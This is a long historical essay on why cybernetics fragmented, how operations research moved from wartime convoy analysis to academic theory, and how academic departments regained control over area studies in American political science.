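The American Society for Cybernetics couldn't make up for the lack of cybernetics departments. A Washington luncheon club, with members from IBM, the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission, founded it in 1964, when some officials feared a "cybernetics gap" with the Soviet Union. In the 1970s the society lost a dispute with the publisher of its journal. The journal continued without the society and published mostly engineering papers, while the society's members were turning to biology and the social sciences.

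### Why McCarthy avoided the word

John McCarthy, then a young mathematician at Dartmouth, helped to organise the 1956 workshop and called its subject "artificial intelligence". He later wrote that he chose the name partly to escape association with cybernetics (McCarthy, 1988). He thought the field's concentration on analogue feedback was misguided, and he didn't want to have to either accept Wiener "as a guru" or argue with him.

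McCarthy gave a more casual account in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007). Asked about the phrase "artificial intelligence", he said that he had to call the workshop something and had a vague feeling of having heard the words before. He didn't mention Wiener in that answer. The two accounts are compatible, since he had only ever called cybernetics one reason among several. But he gave both from memory more than thirty years later, and in 1988 he was annoyed with an author who, he thought, had invented influences on AI's pioneers without asking them.

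The Dartmouth workshop was rather like a Macy conference. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, people came and went, and McCarthy later admitted that he had hoped for far too much from a single summer. But unlike the Macy conferences, the workshop was followed by an AI project at MIT. McCarthy and his colleague Marvin Minsky ran into Jerome Wiesner, the head of a large electronics laboratory there, in a corridor and told him they wanted to start one. They asked for a room, a secretary, two programmers and a keypunch, and Wiesner offered them six graduate students as well.

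A few years later the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider took charge of a new office at ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, and began to fund AI as part of computer science. McCarthy thought AI would have developed much more slowly if he and his colleagues had needed to persuade committees of physicists and psychologists. Licklider and Wiesner had both heard the case for cybernetics as guests at Macy conferences, but they helped AI, its rival, get the students and steady money that cybernetics lacked.

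### Success, loss or myth

*How cybernetics connects computing, counterculture, and design* (Dubberly and Pangaro, 2015) describes cybernetics as "at once everywhere and nowhere" and presents this as one effect of a successful multidisciplinary approach. On this view, it hardly matters that nobody cites Wiener. Merton's "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so widely accepted that people stop citing its source, would explain the missing citations.

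But some of the forgetting looks more like failure. Umpleby complains that researchers on complex systems around the Santa Fe Institute rarely refer to the earlier work, and that people keep reinventing the key ideas, which means the ideas hadn't reached them. Shalizi similarly decided in 2021 that he had been too optimistic in assuming that lessons such as the need for a working feedback channel were common knowledge wherever they were useful.

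The sociologist Andrew Pickering, in Technology and Society, agrees that the descendants of cybernetics are thriving, in fields from robotics to psychiatry, but he regrets that they have lost touch with one another. He believes the Macy members shared a picture of the world, and that without it their successors have little to talk about. Mead said something similar in 1968. She and her colleagues had hoped for a common language in which to solve human problems, and "instead, the whole thing fragmented". Control engineers and neuroscientists could not have saved that hope by adopting more of the mathematics, because no department is responsible for keeping the others in conversation.

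Whitaker doubts that cybernetics was ever very unified. He argues that the story of a harmonious group creating a new science at the conferences is a myth made by admirers. In his view, the 1942 meeting already contained the core ideas, and the ten conferences mainly spread them. The members had changed the conference title twice before they adopted Wiener's word "cybernetics" at the sixth meeting, and they did so only because von Foerster found the existing title too long for his English. When McCulloch had to sum up what they had agreed on after ten conferences, he could say only that they knew one another better and had learned "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves".

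This argument is convincing against the idea that the conferences created cybernetics, but less so against Pickering, because people can quarrel for years and still feel that they share a project. The evidence is also thin. The first five conferences, by all accounts the liveliest, left few records, and Whitaker assembled the society's history of the series himself, so it isn't independent support for his essay. Still, Wiener and von Neumann had both stopped coming by 1951, while the foundation was still paying. The common project was therefore weakening before the funding ended, and the departments were not solely responsible for its breakup.

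### Cybernetics institutions today

The word "cybernetics" is still used in several places, with a different meaning in each. Electrical engineers have a Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society, and the International Sociological Association has a group for sociocybernetics. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology teaches control engineering in a Department of Engineering Cybernetics, and the Australian National University opened a School of Cybernetics in 2021.

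The American Society for Cybernetics has stayed small. It usually had fewer than 400 members in the late 1970s, and Umpleby says it shrank to about a hundred after deciding in 1987 to concentrate on second-order cybernetics, which treats the observer as part of the system. In 2020 a group connected with the society started a series of conversations in the spirit of the Macy conferences. According to the society's *NewMacyMeetings*, the series has since narrowed to the social impact of AI.

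## How operations research turned from military problems to academic mathematics

Wartime operations research existed almost entirely to produce advice, which nobody had expected of the Macy conferences. In December 1941 the British Admiralty created a Directorate of Operational Research (the British form of the name) under the physicist Patrick Blackett. Its study of convoy size shows what the work was like before universities took it up.

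### How large should a convoy be?

Merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in convoys, which warships escorted to protect them from German submarines (U-boats). The Admiralty believed that large convoys were more dangerous, so it favoured about forty ships and allowed no more than sixty. A rule of thumb set the minimum number of escorts for a convoy of N merchant ships at 3 + N/10. According to a passage on the history site Weapons and Warfare that quotes Blackett at length, nobody seemed to know where the rule came from.

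Blackett noticed that the Admiralty's rule for assigning escorts contradicted its belief that large convoys were more dangerous than small ones. Under the rule, three convoys of twenty ships would have five escorts each, fifteen in all, but a single convoy of sixty would have only nine.

His group then went through two years of records. Convoys of fewer than forty ships averaged 32 ships and had lost 2.5% of them, while larger convoys averaged 54 and had lost 1.1%. A large convoy therefore lost no more ships than a small one (about 0.6 compared with 0.8), and each ship in it was less than half as likely to be lost.

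The Admiralty was likely to resist this conclusion, so the group spent several weeks looking for an explanation, partly in the accounts of captured U-boat crews. They decided that a merchant ship's danger depended on three chances:

1. The chance that a U-boat sighted the convoy, which was nearly the same for large and small convoys.
2. The chance that the U-boat then got past the escorts, which depended on the number of escorts per mile of perimeter.
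3. The chance that it sank this particular ship once inside. A U-boat sank the same number of ships in either case, because there were always more than enough targets, so each ship in a large convoy ran a smaller risk.

*The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) explains why the second chance also favours large convoys. A convoy's area grows in proportion to the number of ships, but its perimeter grows only with the square root of that number, so a convoy with four times as many ships has only twice the perimeter. If the Admiralty merged the three convoys of twenty and kept all fifteen escorts, each mile of perimeter would have √3, or about 1.7, times as many escorts as before.

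According to a Naval Submarine League review of a book about Blackett, he found the pattern in the statistics before another analyst supplied the geometry. Blackett tested the conclusion by asking himself how he would want his children to cross the Atlantic.

The advice was to run fewer, larger convoys. After "some weeks of earnest argument", the Admiralty issued new orders in spring 1943, and convoys of up to a hundred ships were soon crossing.

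Losses fell, but it's hard to say how much of the fall was due to convoy size. By then the Allies also had more escorts, better radar and more air cover. In May 1943 they sank 42 U-boats, and Germany temporarily withdrew the rest. American records give a cleaner comparison. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping* is a chapter of the Operations Evaluation Group's *Report No. 51*, a 1946 review of the submarine war by the US Navy's operations researchers. It covers 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. Convoys of 10 to 29 ships lost an average of 0.9 ships, while those of 30 to 49 and of 50 to 69 both lost an average of 1.0. The average number of escorts hardly differed across the three size groups.

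The American analysts also considered the drawbacks of large convoys. In their example, a ship in a convoy of 90 faced about a tenth of the risk of a ship in a convoy of 30, partly because the larger convoy could pool its escorts and aircraft. But larger convoys sail less often and crowd the ports. If a ship spends ten days at sea and its time in port rises from 15 days to 20, each trip takes 30 days instead of 25. The chapter gives the loss of cargo as 20%, but its own figures imply about a sixth. Large convoys were therefore worthwhile only when the danger from submarines outweighed this loss.

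The conclusion also depended on U-boat commanders' usual tactics, which were to attack alone and try to get inside the convoy. Two Royal Navy studies considered what would happen if a group of U-boats stayed outside and fired long-range torpedoes at the whole convoy together. Lloyd and his co-authors ran a computer simulation and found that such attacks would have sunk many more ships in large convoys. The Admiralty had only asked Blackett's group to solve its own problem against the enemy's usual tactics, and the group had done so.

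A study of depth charges, the underwater bombs that aircraft dropped on U-boats, was similarly practical. Aircrews normally set them to explode at 100 or 150 feet, because a U-boat could dive that far between the time its crew saw the aircraft and the explosion. But according to Lancaster University, a charge sank a U-boat only within about 19 feet, and aircrews couldn't aim well at one that had dived. The scientists proposed concentrating on the roughly 40% of U-boats that were still at or near the surface. The Admiralty reduced the setting to 50 feet by the end of 1941 and to 25 feet in the summer of 1942. Attacks became more effective, and 7% of those in the second half of 1942 sank a U-boat.

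Both studies depended on good records and on access to somebody who could change the orders, but neither needed advanced mathematics. *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, an article in the Naval Review, describes an earlier attempt without that access. During the First World War, an electrical engineer named Appleyard, serving as a naval officer, analysed convoy defence mathematically. The Admiralty printed his conclusions early in 1918 and ignored them.

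### From the armed forces to the business schools

Operations research used more advanced mathematics after the war. In 1947 George Dantzig, a mathematician working for the US Air Force, devised the simplex method for linear programming. Linear programming finds the best plan when the goal and the limits are both linear, so that doubling output doubles both the earnings and the materials used.

Suppose a workshop makes t tables and c chairs a week. A table earns £30 and takes two hours of carpentry and one of painting. A chair earns £20 and takes one hour of each. The workshop has 60 hours of carpentry and 40 of painting, so its problem is to

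maximise 30t + 20c, subject to 2t + c ≤ 60, t + c ≤ 40, and t, c ≥ 0.

Making only tables earns £900, and making only chairs earns £800. Making twenty of each uses all the hours and earns the maximum, £1,000. On a graph, the plans within the limits form a four-sided area, and the best plan is at one of its corners. The simplex method moves from corner to corner, improving the plan until no neighbouring corner is better. It works the same way with thousands of products, which are too many to graph.

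A mathematician can then try to answer good questions without visiting a workshop, such as how many steps the method needs, what to do if the answers must be whole numbers, or how to plan if the hours are uncertain.

Researchers soon had journals in which to publish the answers. The Operations Research Society of America started *Operations Research* in 1952, and the Institute of Management Sciences started *Management Science* two years later. By October 1958 the Operations Research Society had reached its fourteenth national meeting, and its council voted to add a bulletin, according to the society's *Fourteenth National Meeting*.

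The research also moved quickly into American universities, especially business schools. Denizel, Usdiken and Tuncalp (2003), in *Drift or Shift?*, connect this with a post-war ambition to create a "science of managing". Business education had until then been largely vocational, and a more scientific subject promised it higher standing in the university. In 1959 two reports, one for the Ford Foundation and one for the Carnegie Corporation, gave this ambition wide publicity. They urged business schools to do more research and teach more mathematics and social science. Operations research already offered the mathematics and a claim to be useful to managers.

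The foundations helped to reform the business schools that took in operations research, though they did not create the field itself. A school that wanted to look scientific could now appoint people for their mathematics, whereas the Admiralty had wanted advice about ships.

### How academic rewards favour new methods

Suppose an assistant professor in the 1960s helps a port shorten its queues, using a method already in the textbooks. The port saves a lot of money. She writes up the work and sends it to a journal.

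The editor asks other researchers to review it. They can't easily check the savings, because the port owns the data and may not want competitors to see it. They also can't tell how much of the improvement came from her advice and how much from a quiet year. Most importantly, the method isn't new. They recommend rejection, perhaps with regret.

She then proves that a certain kind of queueing problem can be solved faster, and the journal accepts the paper. The reviewers can check the proof at their desks. The result applies to any queue that meets its assumptions, so other researchers can extend and cite it even if no port ever uses it.

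A few years later, her department decides whether to give her tenure. Her colleagues count her publications and ask professors at other universities for their opinions. Those professors have read the proof but have never heard of the port. She gets tenure because of the proof and advises her doctoral students to look for similar problems. She also starts reviewing papers, and applies the same standards that others applied to hers.

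Each of these people makes a reasonable decision about originality or evidence, but together their decisions pull the field away from its mission, even if none of them dislikes practical work. Reviewers, unlike admirals, lose nothing if a method is never used. Whitley's theory of reputations would predict much the same drift.

This account explains why the field would drift towards theory, but not when. If tenure and promotion were the main cause, we might expect theory to spread gradually, as professors trained successors and replaced the practitioners.

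### What the critics thought had happened

Russell Ackoff, an American who co-wrote one of the first textbooks, was among the best-known critics. As Denizel and her co-authors point out, he had originally wanted the field to become more academic. In 1962 he called for students and faculty "devoting themselves exclusively to operational research". He argued that without research the field would lose its place among the sciences and managers would see it as "a mere tool".

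By 1973 Ackoff was complaining about what operations research had become. *Paradigm Change in Operations Research*, a history of the debate, lists his later papers "The future of operational research is past" (1979) and "OR, a post mortem" (1987). He argued that the field had come to define itself by its techniques. In his view, its members looked for problems that fitted their models and simplified other problems until they fitted too. Managers, whose real problems are rarely neat, stopped bringing them the important questions, he said.

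Corbett and Van Wassenhove (1993), in *The Natural Drift*, thought that counting theoretical and practical papers missed part of the problem. They divided the field's work into three kinds:

- Management consulting uses standard methods to solve a client's problem. An example is a 1958 article that applied linear programming in a textile mill.
- Management engineering adapts existing methods in a fundamentally new way because the client's problem requires it.
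- Management science develops new results to add to the discipline's knowledge. An example is a 1978 article, "Minimizing a submodular function on a lattice".

(The textile and lattice articles are examples that Denizel and her co-authors chose when they used a refined version of this scheme.)

Corbett and Van Wassenhove suggested that a "natural drift" had carried people towards consulting and science, leaving management engineering, which lies between them, underdeveloped. They regarded management engineering as the original spirit of operations research. The convoy study is a good example, since Blackett's group applied ordinary statistics to a question that nobody had thought to settle that way. If management engineering shrinks, consultants have no new methods and theorists don't learn which problems matter. Corbett and Van Wassenhove still concluded that "all is not lost".

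A year later, Reisman and Kirschnick (1994), in *The devolution of OR/MS*, tried to measure the change. ("OR/MS" stands for operations research and management science, which most authors treat as one field.) They graded articles from 1962 and 1992 in *Operations Research* and *Management Science* on a five-point scale from theory to application. They also graded articles in *Interfaces*, a journal for more practical work, but started from 1972 because it was newer.

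Their counts show little change, although their title suggests a decline. In 1962 "untested theory" already took up more than half the space in the two older journals, and what they called true applications took up 30%. Thirty years later, untested theory still took up more than half the space and true applications less than a third. But another author had observed that most papers in the 1952 volume of *Operations Research* dealt with applications. The big change therefore seems to have come between 1952 and 1962, long before most of the complaints.

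### An early shift rather than a slow drift

Denizel, Usdiken and Tuncalp tested this with a random sample of 300 articles from six journals, 100 from each of three periods. They classified each article by features such as whether it concerned a real organisation, whether it used that organisation's data, and whether its problem or method was new. The two who did the coding agreed with each other on 77% of a trial set of 30 articles, and an outside professor agreed with them on 80% and 83%, which is reasonable for this kind of judgement.

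The table gives the share of articles that they classified as management science, the theoretical kind, by where the first author worked.

| First author's location | 1958–62 | 1978–82 | 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 76.7% (56 of 73) | 68.5% (50 of 73) | 69.8% (37 of 53) |
| Britain | 20.0% (3 of 15) | 25.0% (3 of 12) | 50.0% (6 of 12) |
| Other countries | 75.0% (9 of 12) | 86.7% (13 of 15) | 57.1% (20 of 35) |

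Theory's share was about three-quarters around 1960 and, if anything, fell slightly over the later periods. A slow drift toward theory in North America should have produced a low share at first and a higher one in each later period. The slight fall could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from these counts gives a 95% range for the change between the first and last periods, from a fall of 23 percentage points to a rise of 9. The sample is too small to show that nothing changed, but a large rise in theory across these journals is unlikely.

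Management engineering didn't shrink overall either. Its share of North American articles rose from 16.4% to 26.0%, then fell to 22.6%. This is evidence against a natural drift in the journals, but Corbett and Van Wassenhove could reply that most consulting never appears in a journal, so the balance of the whole profession might still have changed.

A more serious difficulty is that *Interfaces* began in 1971, so the first sample contains none of its articles, while the second has nine and the third fifteen. If applied papers moved there, the two older American journals could have become more theoretical while the overall share stayed level. *Drift or Shift?* gives no breakdown by journal, so it can't rule out this later drift. The early shift is still well supported, because theory was already dominant around 1960.

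Authorship, however, did shift gradually toward academics. Around 1960, 42.5% of the North American articles had a first author outside a university. By the late 1990s, fewer than one author in seven was a non-academic.

The early articles don't fit the explanation that professors drove out practical work. In North America around 1960, about 77% of articles by non-academics were theoretical, almost the same share as for academics, even though most of the non-academics didn't need tenure. Some may have worked at research organisations such as RAND, which employed mathematicians and did much of its work for the Air Force. Companies may also have kept their applied work secret, so their employees could publish only theory.

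Peer review could still have favoured theory, because it applies to all authors whether or not they want tenure. Tenure matters more in the later figures, which show that by the late 1990s theory made up 74% of academics' articles but only 43% of those by non-academics. The academic reward system probably preserved and strengthened an existing preference for theory in American journals.

The two foundation reports can't have started the shift either, because they appeared in 1959 and Ackoff had already described American operations research as "very largely methods-and-technique oriented" in 1957. The reports may have made the change harder to reverse by encouraging more business schools to hire and promote people for research.

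If the balance hardly changed after 1960, it's odd that the complaints grew louder in the 1970s and again around 1990. Denizel and her co-authors suggest that the later complaints were part of a wider demand for business research that managers could use. Funders had begun to want closer ties with practitioners, and rankings of MBA programmes put pressure on the schools. Critics may therefore have been describing a loss as recent when it had happened while many of them were students.

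### Why Britain was different

In Britain, operations researchers stayed close to their clients for longer. Practitioners led the professional society, whose journal was edited with their needs in mind. British universities set up business schools on the American model only after the mid-1960s, and practitioners who took academic posts led the subject's entry into universities. Much British work was done for the public sector or for whole industries, which made it easier to publish than work for a single company.

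Around 1960, 12 of the 15 British articles in the sample had non-academic first authors, and only 3 of the 15 were theoretical. Over all three periods, 31% of British articles were theoretical, compared with 72% of North American ones. Despite the small number of British articles, this difference is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The trend within Britain is much less certain. Theory rose from 20% to 50% of articles, but that was only from three articles to six. The rise was not statistically significant in the main sample, and in a check with extra articles from the late 1990s it was significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. By then the British authors were overwhelmingly academics, as in America.

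The comparison suggests that a field's early institutions can influence it for decades. It also partly supports the academic-reward explanation, because theory arrived later in Britain, where universities took up the subject later. But Britain also had different clients, with different rules about what people could publish, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tenure.

The other countries mostly followed the American pattern at first, often because they had learned the subject from Americans and taught it in universities early. Their articles became more practical in the late 1990s, so an academic field can move back towards applications. North American authors, who dominated the journals, showed little sign of doing so.

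### The case for the mathematics

Opponents of these critics can point to the practical uses of the mathematics. Airlines use methods descended from linear programming to assign crews to flights, as do oil refineries to decide how to blend fuels and delivery companies to plan routes. Many of these uses depend on theoretical work on finding whole-number solutions and solving very large problems. No single client would have had much reason to pay for that work, but one good algorithm can help thousands of clients, many more than a study of a single port would.

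Even very abstract papers can prove useful. The 1978 article about submodular functions on a lattice studies no organisation and uses no data, and Denizel and her co-authors use it as their example of the most theoretical category. Economists later used its mathematics to analyse how competing firms respond to one another's prices and investments. If a reviewer in 1978 had insisted that the work have a client, economists would have got this mathematics later or not at all.

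This is a good argument for letting some researchers do theory. It's less convincing as an answer to Ackoff, because his complaint was about who still had the job of understanding a manager's problem before choosing a method, and better algorithms don't replace that work. Ideally a field would have theorists and people who study managers' problems in regular contact, which is what Corbett and Van Wassenhove wanted from management engineering.

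The success stories also leave out the papers that nobody used. To judge whether the balance was right, we would need to know how often untested theory was eventually applied and how long that took, which the journal counts don't measure.

### Where the applied work went

Some applied operations research stayed with the armed forces, and some moved to consulting firms and specialist groups inside companies. Practitioners could publish in *Interfaces* from 1971, and *Operations Research* added a section on practice in 1984. These outlets helped people share applied work, but they also made it possible to treat practice as a separate category and leave the rest of the leading journals to theory.

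A place in universities did not guarantee the field's security either. By the 1990s, operations researchers were worried about the independent departments that had disappeared and about losing their place in the core MBA curriculum. Some companies had also lost their operations-research groups. Some of the work continued under other names, such as operations management and, later, analytics. The main American association, which now publishes *Operations Research*, describes itself as serving people in "operations research (O.R.) and analytics".

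## How departments regained control over area studies

American patrons gave area studies, the combined study of one region's languages, history and politics, a large number of university centres with their own money, which cybernetics never had. Many of these centres still exist, but the professors who used them depended on ordinary departments for their jobs. When the outside money shrank in the 1990s, department heads regained much of their power over careers in the subject.

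### Who paid, and what they wanted

*Contextualizing the Contextualizers* (Busse, Valbjørn and colleagues, 2024) traces American area studies to the 1920s and 1930s, when the Carnegie and Rockefeller foundations helped start them. Their main expansion came after the Second World War. In 1947 the geographer Robert Hall, writing for the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), a non-profit that plans and funds research, urged universities to make area studies permanent. The United States had become a global power with few experts on the regions where it now had interests, whereas European empires had built up such expertise over centuries.

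The Ford Foundation became the largest private patron, giving about $270 million to 34 universities for language and area studies between 1953 and 1966. In 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the federal government began funding them too, through Title VI of the National Defense Education Act. Title VI, now part of the Higher Education Act, paid for 19 university centres at first and about a hundred in recent years.

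The government mainly wanted experts it could use, but many scholars also hoped to correct their own disciplines, which tended to treat Western experience as the normal case. Busse and colleagues quote the political scientist Leonard Binder, who wrote in 1976 that "what we know about ourselves is an inadequate basis for understanding others".

### Money in the centre, jobs in the department

Suppose a political scientist in 1975 studies Indonesia. Her university's Southeast Asia centre pays for her flights to Jakarta, her students' fellowships and a regular seminar with historians and anthropologists. The political science department pays her salary, and its professors vote on her tenure.

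*Area Studies and the Discipline* (Bates 1997) compared such departments to federations. Robert Bates was a Harvard political scientist who had done much of his work on Africa. He specialized in comparative politics, which for American scholars mostly meant the politics of other countries. Scholars in this subfield belonged to half-independent area units with their own money for seminars, administrators, fellowships, research and travel, so they had little reason to defer to the head of the department.

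This arrangement suited patrons, who could support a specialist on Indonesia without persuading a university to create a new kind of professorship. It also suited the specialist, who could apply for a job at any university that taught political science. But people whom the patron did not pay still made the most important decision, which was who got a permanent post. The centres had budgets but lacked the protected job market that Stephen Turner thinks a field needs.

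### The quarrel of the 1990s

By the early 1990s, area specialists feared rational choice theory more than any other approach. It explains politics by assuming that people choose whatever best serves their aims, given what they expect others to do. Its supporters often write their arguments as mathematical models, and the same model can in principle describe politicians in both Tokyo and Washington.

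In 1994 two specialists on Japan, Chalmers Johnson and E. B. Keehn, attacked the theory in "A Disaster in the Making", an article in the magazine *The National Interest*. One target was *Japan's Political Marketplace*, a book in which Mark Ramseyer and Frances Rosenbluth argued that Japan's ruling politicians controlled its civil servants. Johnson had made his name by arguing nearly the opposite, that elite civil servants had steered the country's economic growth.

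It is hard to tell from outside which view is right. If ministers rarely overrule their officials, the officials may be in charge, or they may already be doing what they know ministers want. Johnson and Keehn accused the theorists of forcing American assumptions onto Japan, and thought that answering such questions required people who knew its language and institutions. They also worried about jobs, because a department that believed in a universal theory might see no need for anyone who could read Japanese.

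Two years later, the SSRC and the American Council of Learned Societies abolished the joint committees through which they had supported research on each region. According to Busse and colleagues, the councils reasoned that the social sciences now needed fewer in-depth studies of particular regions and more work on themes of global relevance. Some large foundations withdrew their support around the same time.

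Bates commented on the decision in a letter to other specialists in comparative politics. John Harbeson, a political scientist in New York, replied in a journal of the African Studies Association. His rejoinder, *Area Studies and the Disciplines* (1997), quotes the letter's most provocative claim, that "the consensus has formed that area studies has failed to generate scientific knowledge", and presents Bates as using the end of the committees to announce this verdict. The rejoinder is some evidence that there was no consensus.

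Harbeson also reports that Bates regretted the falling investment as a loss to the social sciences, and a badly timed one, because political scientists were only then becoming able to use knowledge of regions rigorously. Bates championed rational choice theory, but not uncritically. In the APSA-CP Newsletter (1997), published by the American Political Science Association's comparative politics section, he complained that his colleagues followed fads, and he listed rational choice among the approaches they had converted to wholesale.

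### How a budget cut changed careers

Bates's 1997 article describes how a loss of money outside the department could change what people studied inside it. His account has five steps.

1. Outside money falls. Worries about government deficits led to cuts in higher education, and the end of the Cold War made area training seem less urgent. Bates had expected the foundations to soften the blow. They cut their support alongside the government instead, for reasons he said he didn't fully understand.
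2. Department heads gain power. A specialist who used to get travel money and fellowships from a centre now has fewer places to go for them.
3. The discipline's standards decide promotion. Colleagues ask what her work adds to political science, and give less weight to how well she knows Indonesia.
4. Students adapt. They have limited time and money, so when they must choose between a course in African history and one in econometrics (statistical methods for economic data), many choose econometrics.
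5. A new generation takes over. "Old field hands", in Bates's phrase, give way to "young technicians". People in mid-career suffer most, because they trained under one set of standards and face judgement under another. Some departments refuse to promote them in the hope of hiring somebody better from the younger group.

Departments can regain control over area studies while the centres stay open. A department can even keep a post in African politics and fill it with someone whose main skill is statistics.

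Bates gave no figures, and he limited his account to political science because he had found that other disciplines differed greatly. But records from three large funders of overseas research fit the fourth step. Students in political science and sociology won a smaller share of the awards over time, probably in part because their departments were teaching more statistics and less language, history and culture.

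The history of earlier complaints also supports him. *Debating the Direction of Comparative Politics* (Munck and Snyder 2007) notes that political scientists who wanted more general theories had already criticised area studies in the 1950s. Area studies then grew greatly in the 1960s and 1970s, partly because many scholars thought the rival theories too abstract to fit poorer countries. Ford and Title VI money was also plentiful for much of that period. Similar criticism did far more damage in the 1990s, when specialists could get less support from the centres.

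Comparative politics might have moved towards general theory even with generous funding because, as Bates himself pointed out, ideas were changing at the same time as budgets. Researchers on American politics had realised that a single country offers too little variation. For example, the United States has no prime ministers to compare with its presidents. Then authoritarian governments fell in many countries, and methods for studying elections, parties and central banks became useful in places where they had hardly applied before.

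A better test would compare countries in which only the money or only the ideas changed. Busse and colleagues bring together research that allows a rough comparison. In interviews from the 2000s, American scholars were more concerned about the dispute than European ones, and in some parts of the world it hardly took place. This suggests that something about American universities mattered, though not necessarily the funding.

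### Bates's proposal for a synthesis

Bates thought that political scientists should learn to combine local knowledge with formal theory. His example was the anthropologist Elizabeth Colson's research on the Plateau Tonga of Zambia. The Tonga lived peacefully, shared their belongings and made decisions in village assemblies, but they privately feared their neighbours' envy and anger. Colson concluded that this fear kept the peace, because people took great care not to provoke one another.

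In the language of game theory, courtesy is an equilibrium here, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to behave differently. A very simple model is enough to show why. Suppose a villager could gain g by taking a neighbour's grain, but expects the neighbour to retaliate with probability p and to cause a loss of L. Courtesy pays as long as

pL > g.

If the grain is worth 10 and retaliation would cost 200, the villager will leave it alone whenever she thinks the chance of retaliation is above 5%. Since nobody takes any grain, nobody finds out whether the neighbours are really so dangerous, and the fear can last for generations. The model also implies that courtesy should weaken wherever retaliation becomes less likely or less harmful, a testable prediction that Colson's story alone might not suggest.

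Bates argued that the theory needs local knowledge just as much. Suppose the head of a family refuses to help a young man with bride wealth, the payment a groom's family makes to the bride's. The refusal may start a quarrel, or it may punish the young man for something he did earlier. A game theorist would treat these as opposites, because the first breaks cooperation and the second helps enforce it. Only someone who knows the family's history can tell which it is. The Japanese ministers who rarely overrule their officials present the same problem.

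Few people can learn both a difficult language and advanced statistics before their tenure decision, so Bates wanted departments to change their rules. He wanted them to give students of comparative politics more time to finish their doctorates, although universities were trying to make doctorates shorter. He also wanted tenure committees to consider what young scholars had taken the time to learn, such as whether a statistician had studied the history of her region in her first years, or whether an area specialist had taken courses in statistics or economics. Finally, he wanted new grants for mid-career scholars to return to the classroom, like those the SSRC had once used to help create economic history.

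These suggestions were sensible, but they relied on the goodwill of the departments that had just gained power. Bates's own test of reconciliation was one-sided. He wrote that a specialist should be able to tell a dean or department head what the study of her area has contributed to the discipline, and he was "afraid" that specialists would increasingly have to do so. He proposed no similar test requiring theorists to satisfy experts on Zambia.

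### Did rational choice theory win?

Some supporters of formal theory expected it to do well. Barry Weingast of Stanford, writing in the same APSA-CP Newsletter as Bates, described a conference on the formal theory of political institutions with over seventy participants, nearly all of whom were working on comparative politics. He took this as a sign that formal theory had a bright future in the subfield.

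Munck and Snyder later classified 319 articles published from 1989 to 2004 in three leading American journals, *Comparative Political Studies*, *Comparative Politics* and *World Politics*. About half of the articles tried to develop a theory, and only 4.4% of those (seven articles) used formal deduction.

Area studies looked much healthier in the articles, 70.2% of which dealt with a single region of the world. Of the articles with empirical analysis, 63.3% relied mainly on words and 36.7% mainly on numbers. Munck and Snyder concluded that the choice between an old area-studies approach and a new economic one rested on largely unsupported assumptions about what people in the field did.

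The counts are strong evidence that rational choice theorists did not take over these journals, but weaker evidence that area studies survived, because Munck and Snyder counted any research on one region as area studies. A statistical analysis of French election returns would qualify even if its author read no French. Western Europe was the most studied region, appearing in 41.0% of articles, compared with 12.4% for sub-Saharan Africa, 6.9% for Southeast Asia and 5.9% for South Asia.

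Another count suggests that even the attention Africa received was concentrated on a few countries. Crossman (2019) cites a study by Yoonjin Song of the two top comparative politics journals from 1990 to 2015. Only 8% of their articles focused on African countries, and five countries accounted for three-quarters of those. Nearly fifty other countries therefore shared about 2% of the articles. Specialists may have published on these countries in area journals or books, which neither count covers, but such publications may have helped them less with a political science tenure committee.

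Journal counts also can't show whether Bates was right about careers. An article on Indonesia counts the same whether its author got tenure for knowing Indonesia or for a clever statistical method. To test his account properly, researchers would need the records of hiring and promotion committees, including those on candidates they turned down.

### The return of single-country research

Political scientists have since become more interested in individual countries. Pepinsky (2018) released a dataset on articles in six journals between 1965 and 2017, which he had collected for the essay "The Return of the Single Country Study". The largest recent assessment is *Comparative Politics and the New Area Studies*, a preprint by Jordan Gans-Morse, Daniel Gingerich and Thomas Pepinsky, not yet peer reviewed when it appeared in October 2025. It draws on roughly 4,500 articles published in leading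 journals from 1980 to 2020 and a 2022–23 survey of American Political Science Association members.

The preprint finds that research has moved from theory towards evidence, and from datasets covering many countries towards work on particular countries and regions. Researchers study smaller units, such as voters or villages, more often than whole states. Their work was once mainly descriptive, but they now try to establish causes more often. The preprint also examines language training and fieldwork. It concludes that area studies and political science have become increasingly compatible, though it calls the state of area studies fragile.

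The shift towards studying causes helps explain the shift towards studying single countries. A researcher who wants to know whether information about corruption changes how people vote won't learn much from comparing fifty countries, because they differ in many other ways. But she can give the information to randomly chosen villages in one country and compare them with the rest. To do this, she needs to know which villages to include in the study and how to ask questions there, so a method that wasn't developed to study particular regions can still create a demand for local knowledge.

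Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Pepinsky had already suggested in *Area Studies and Comparative Politics* that area specialists had in effect beaten the theorists. He wrote that hardly anyone talked about rational choice theory any more, and that political scientists who knew Russia and Ukraine were explaining the war to the public. Tenure committees, he added, generally valued such work, though not as a replacement for peer-reviewed research.

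The government had originally paid for knowledge it could use, but Munck and Snyder found little sign that comparative researchers aimed to inform policy decisions. Pepinsky's examples suggest an improvement, although explaining a war to newspaper readers is different from advising a government. He isn't neutral, since he directed Cornell's Southeast Asia Program, a Title VI centre. But he admits that quantitative research has displaced qualitative research, and that much is lost as a result.

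Dawn Teele (2019) is much less positive about the same period. She describes an "Americanization" of comparative politics, in which researchers test hypotheses from the United States abroad without asking whether they fit. She also points to the growth of experiments on individual behaviour, which leave institutions aside, and to an arms race in publishing. She thinks young scholars find it safest to ask small questions. The corruption experiment could easily be an example of what worries her. Although it takes place in one country and may need excellent local assistants, its question could come entirely from American research on voters.

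Duck of Minerva's *The hypothetical science*, a blog post on the popularity of survey experiments, explains how hiring spreads the method. As interest in experiments grew, universities with doctoral programmes wanted professors who could teach experimental methods, so that their students could get jobs. Those students then added to the number of people doing experiments. Departments can reproduce any method they favour through the people they appoint, whether or not it involves rational choice theory.

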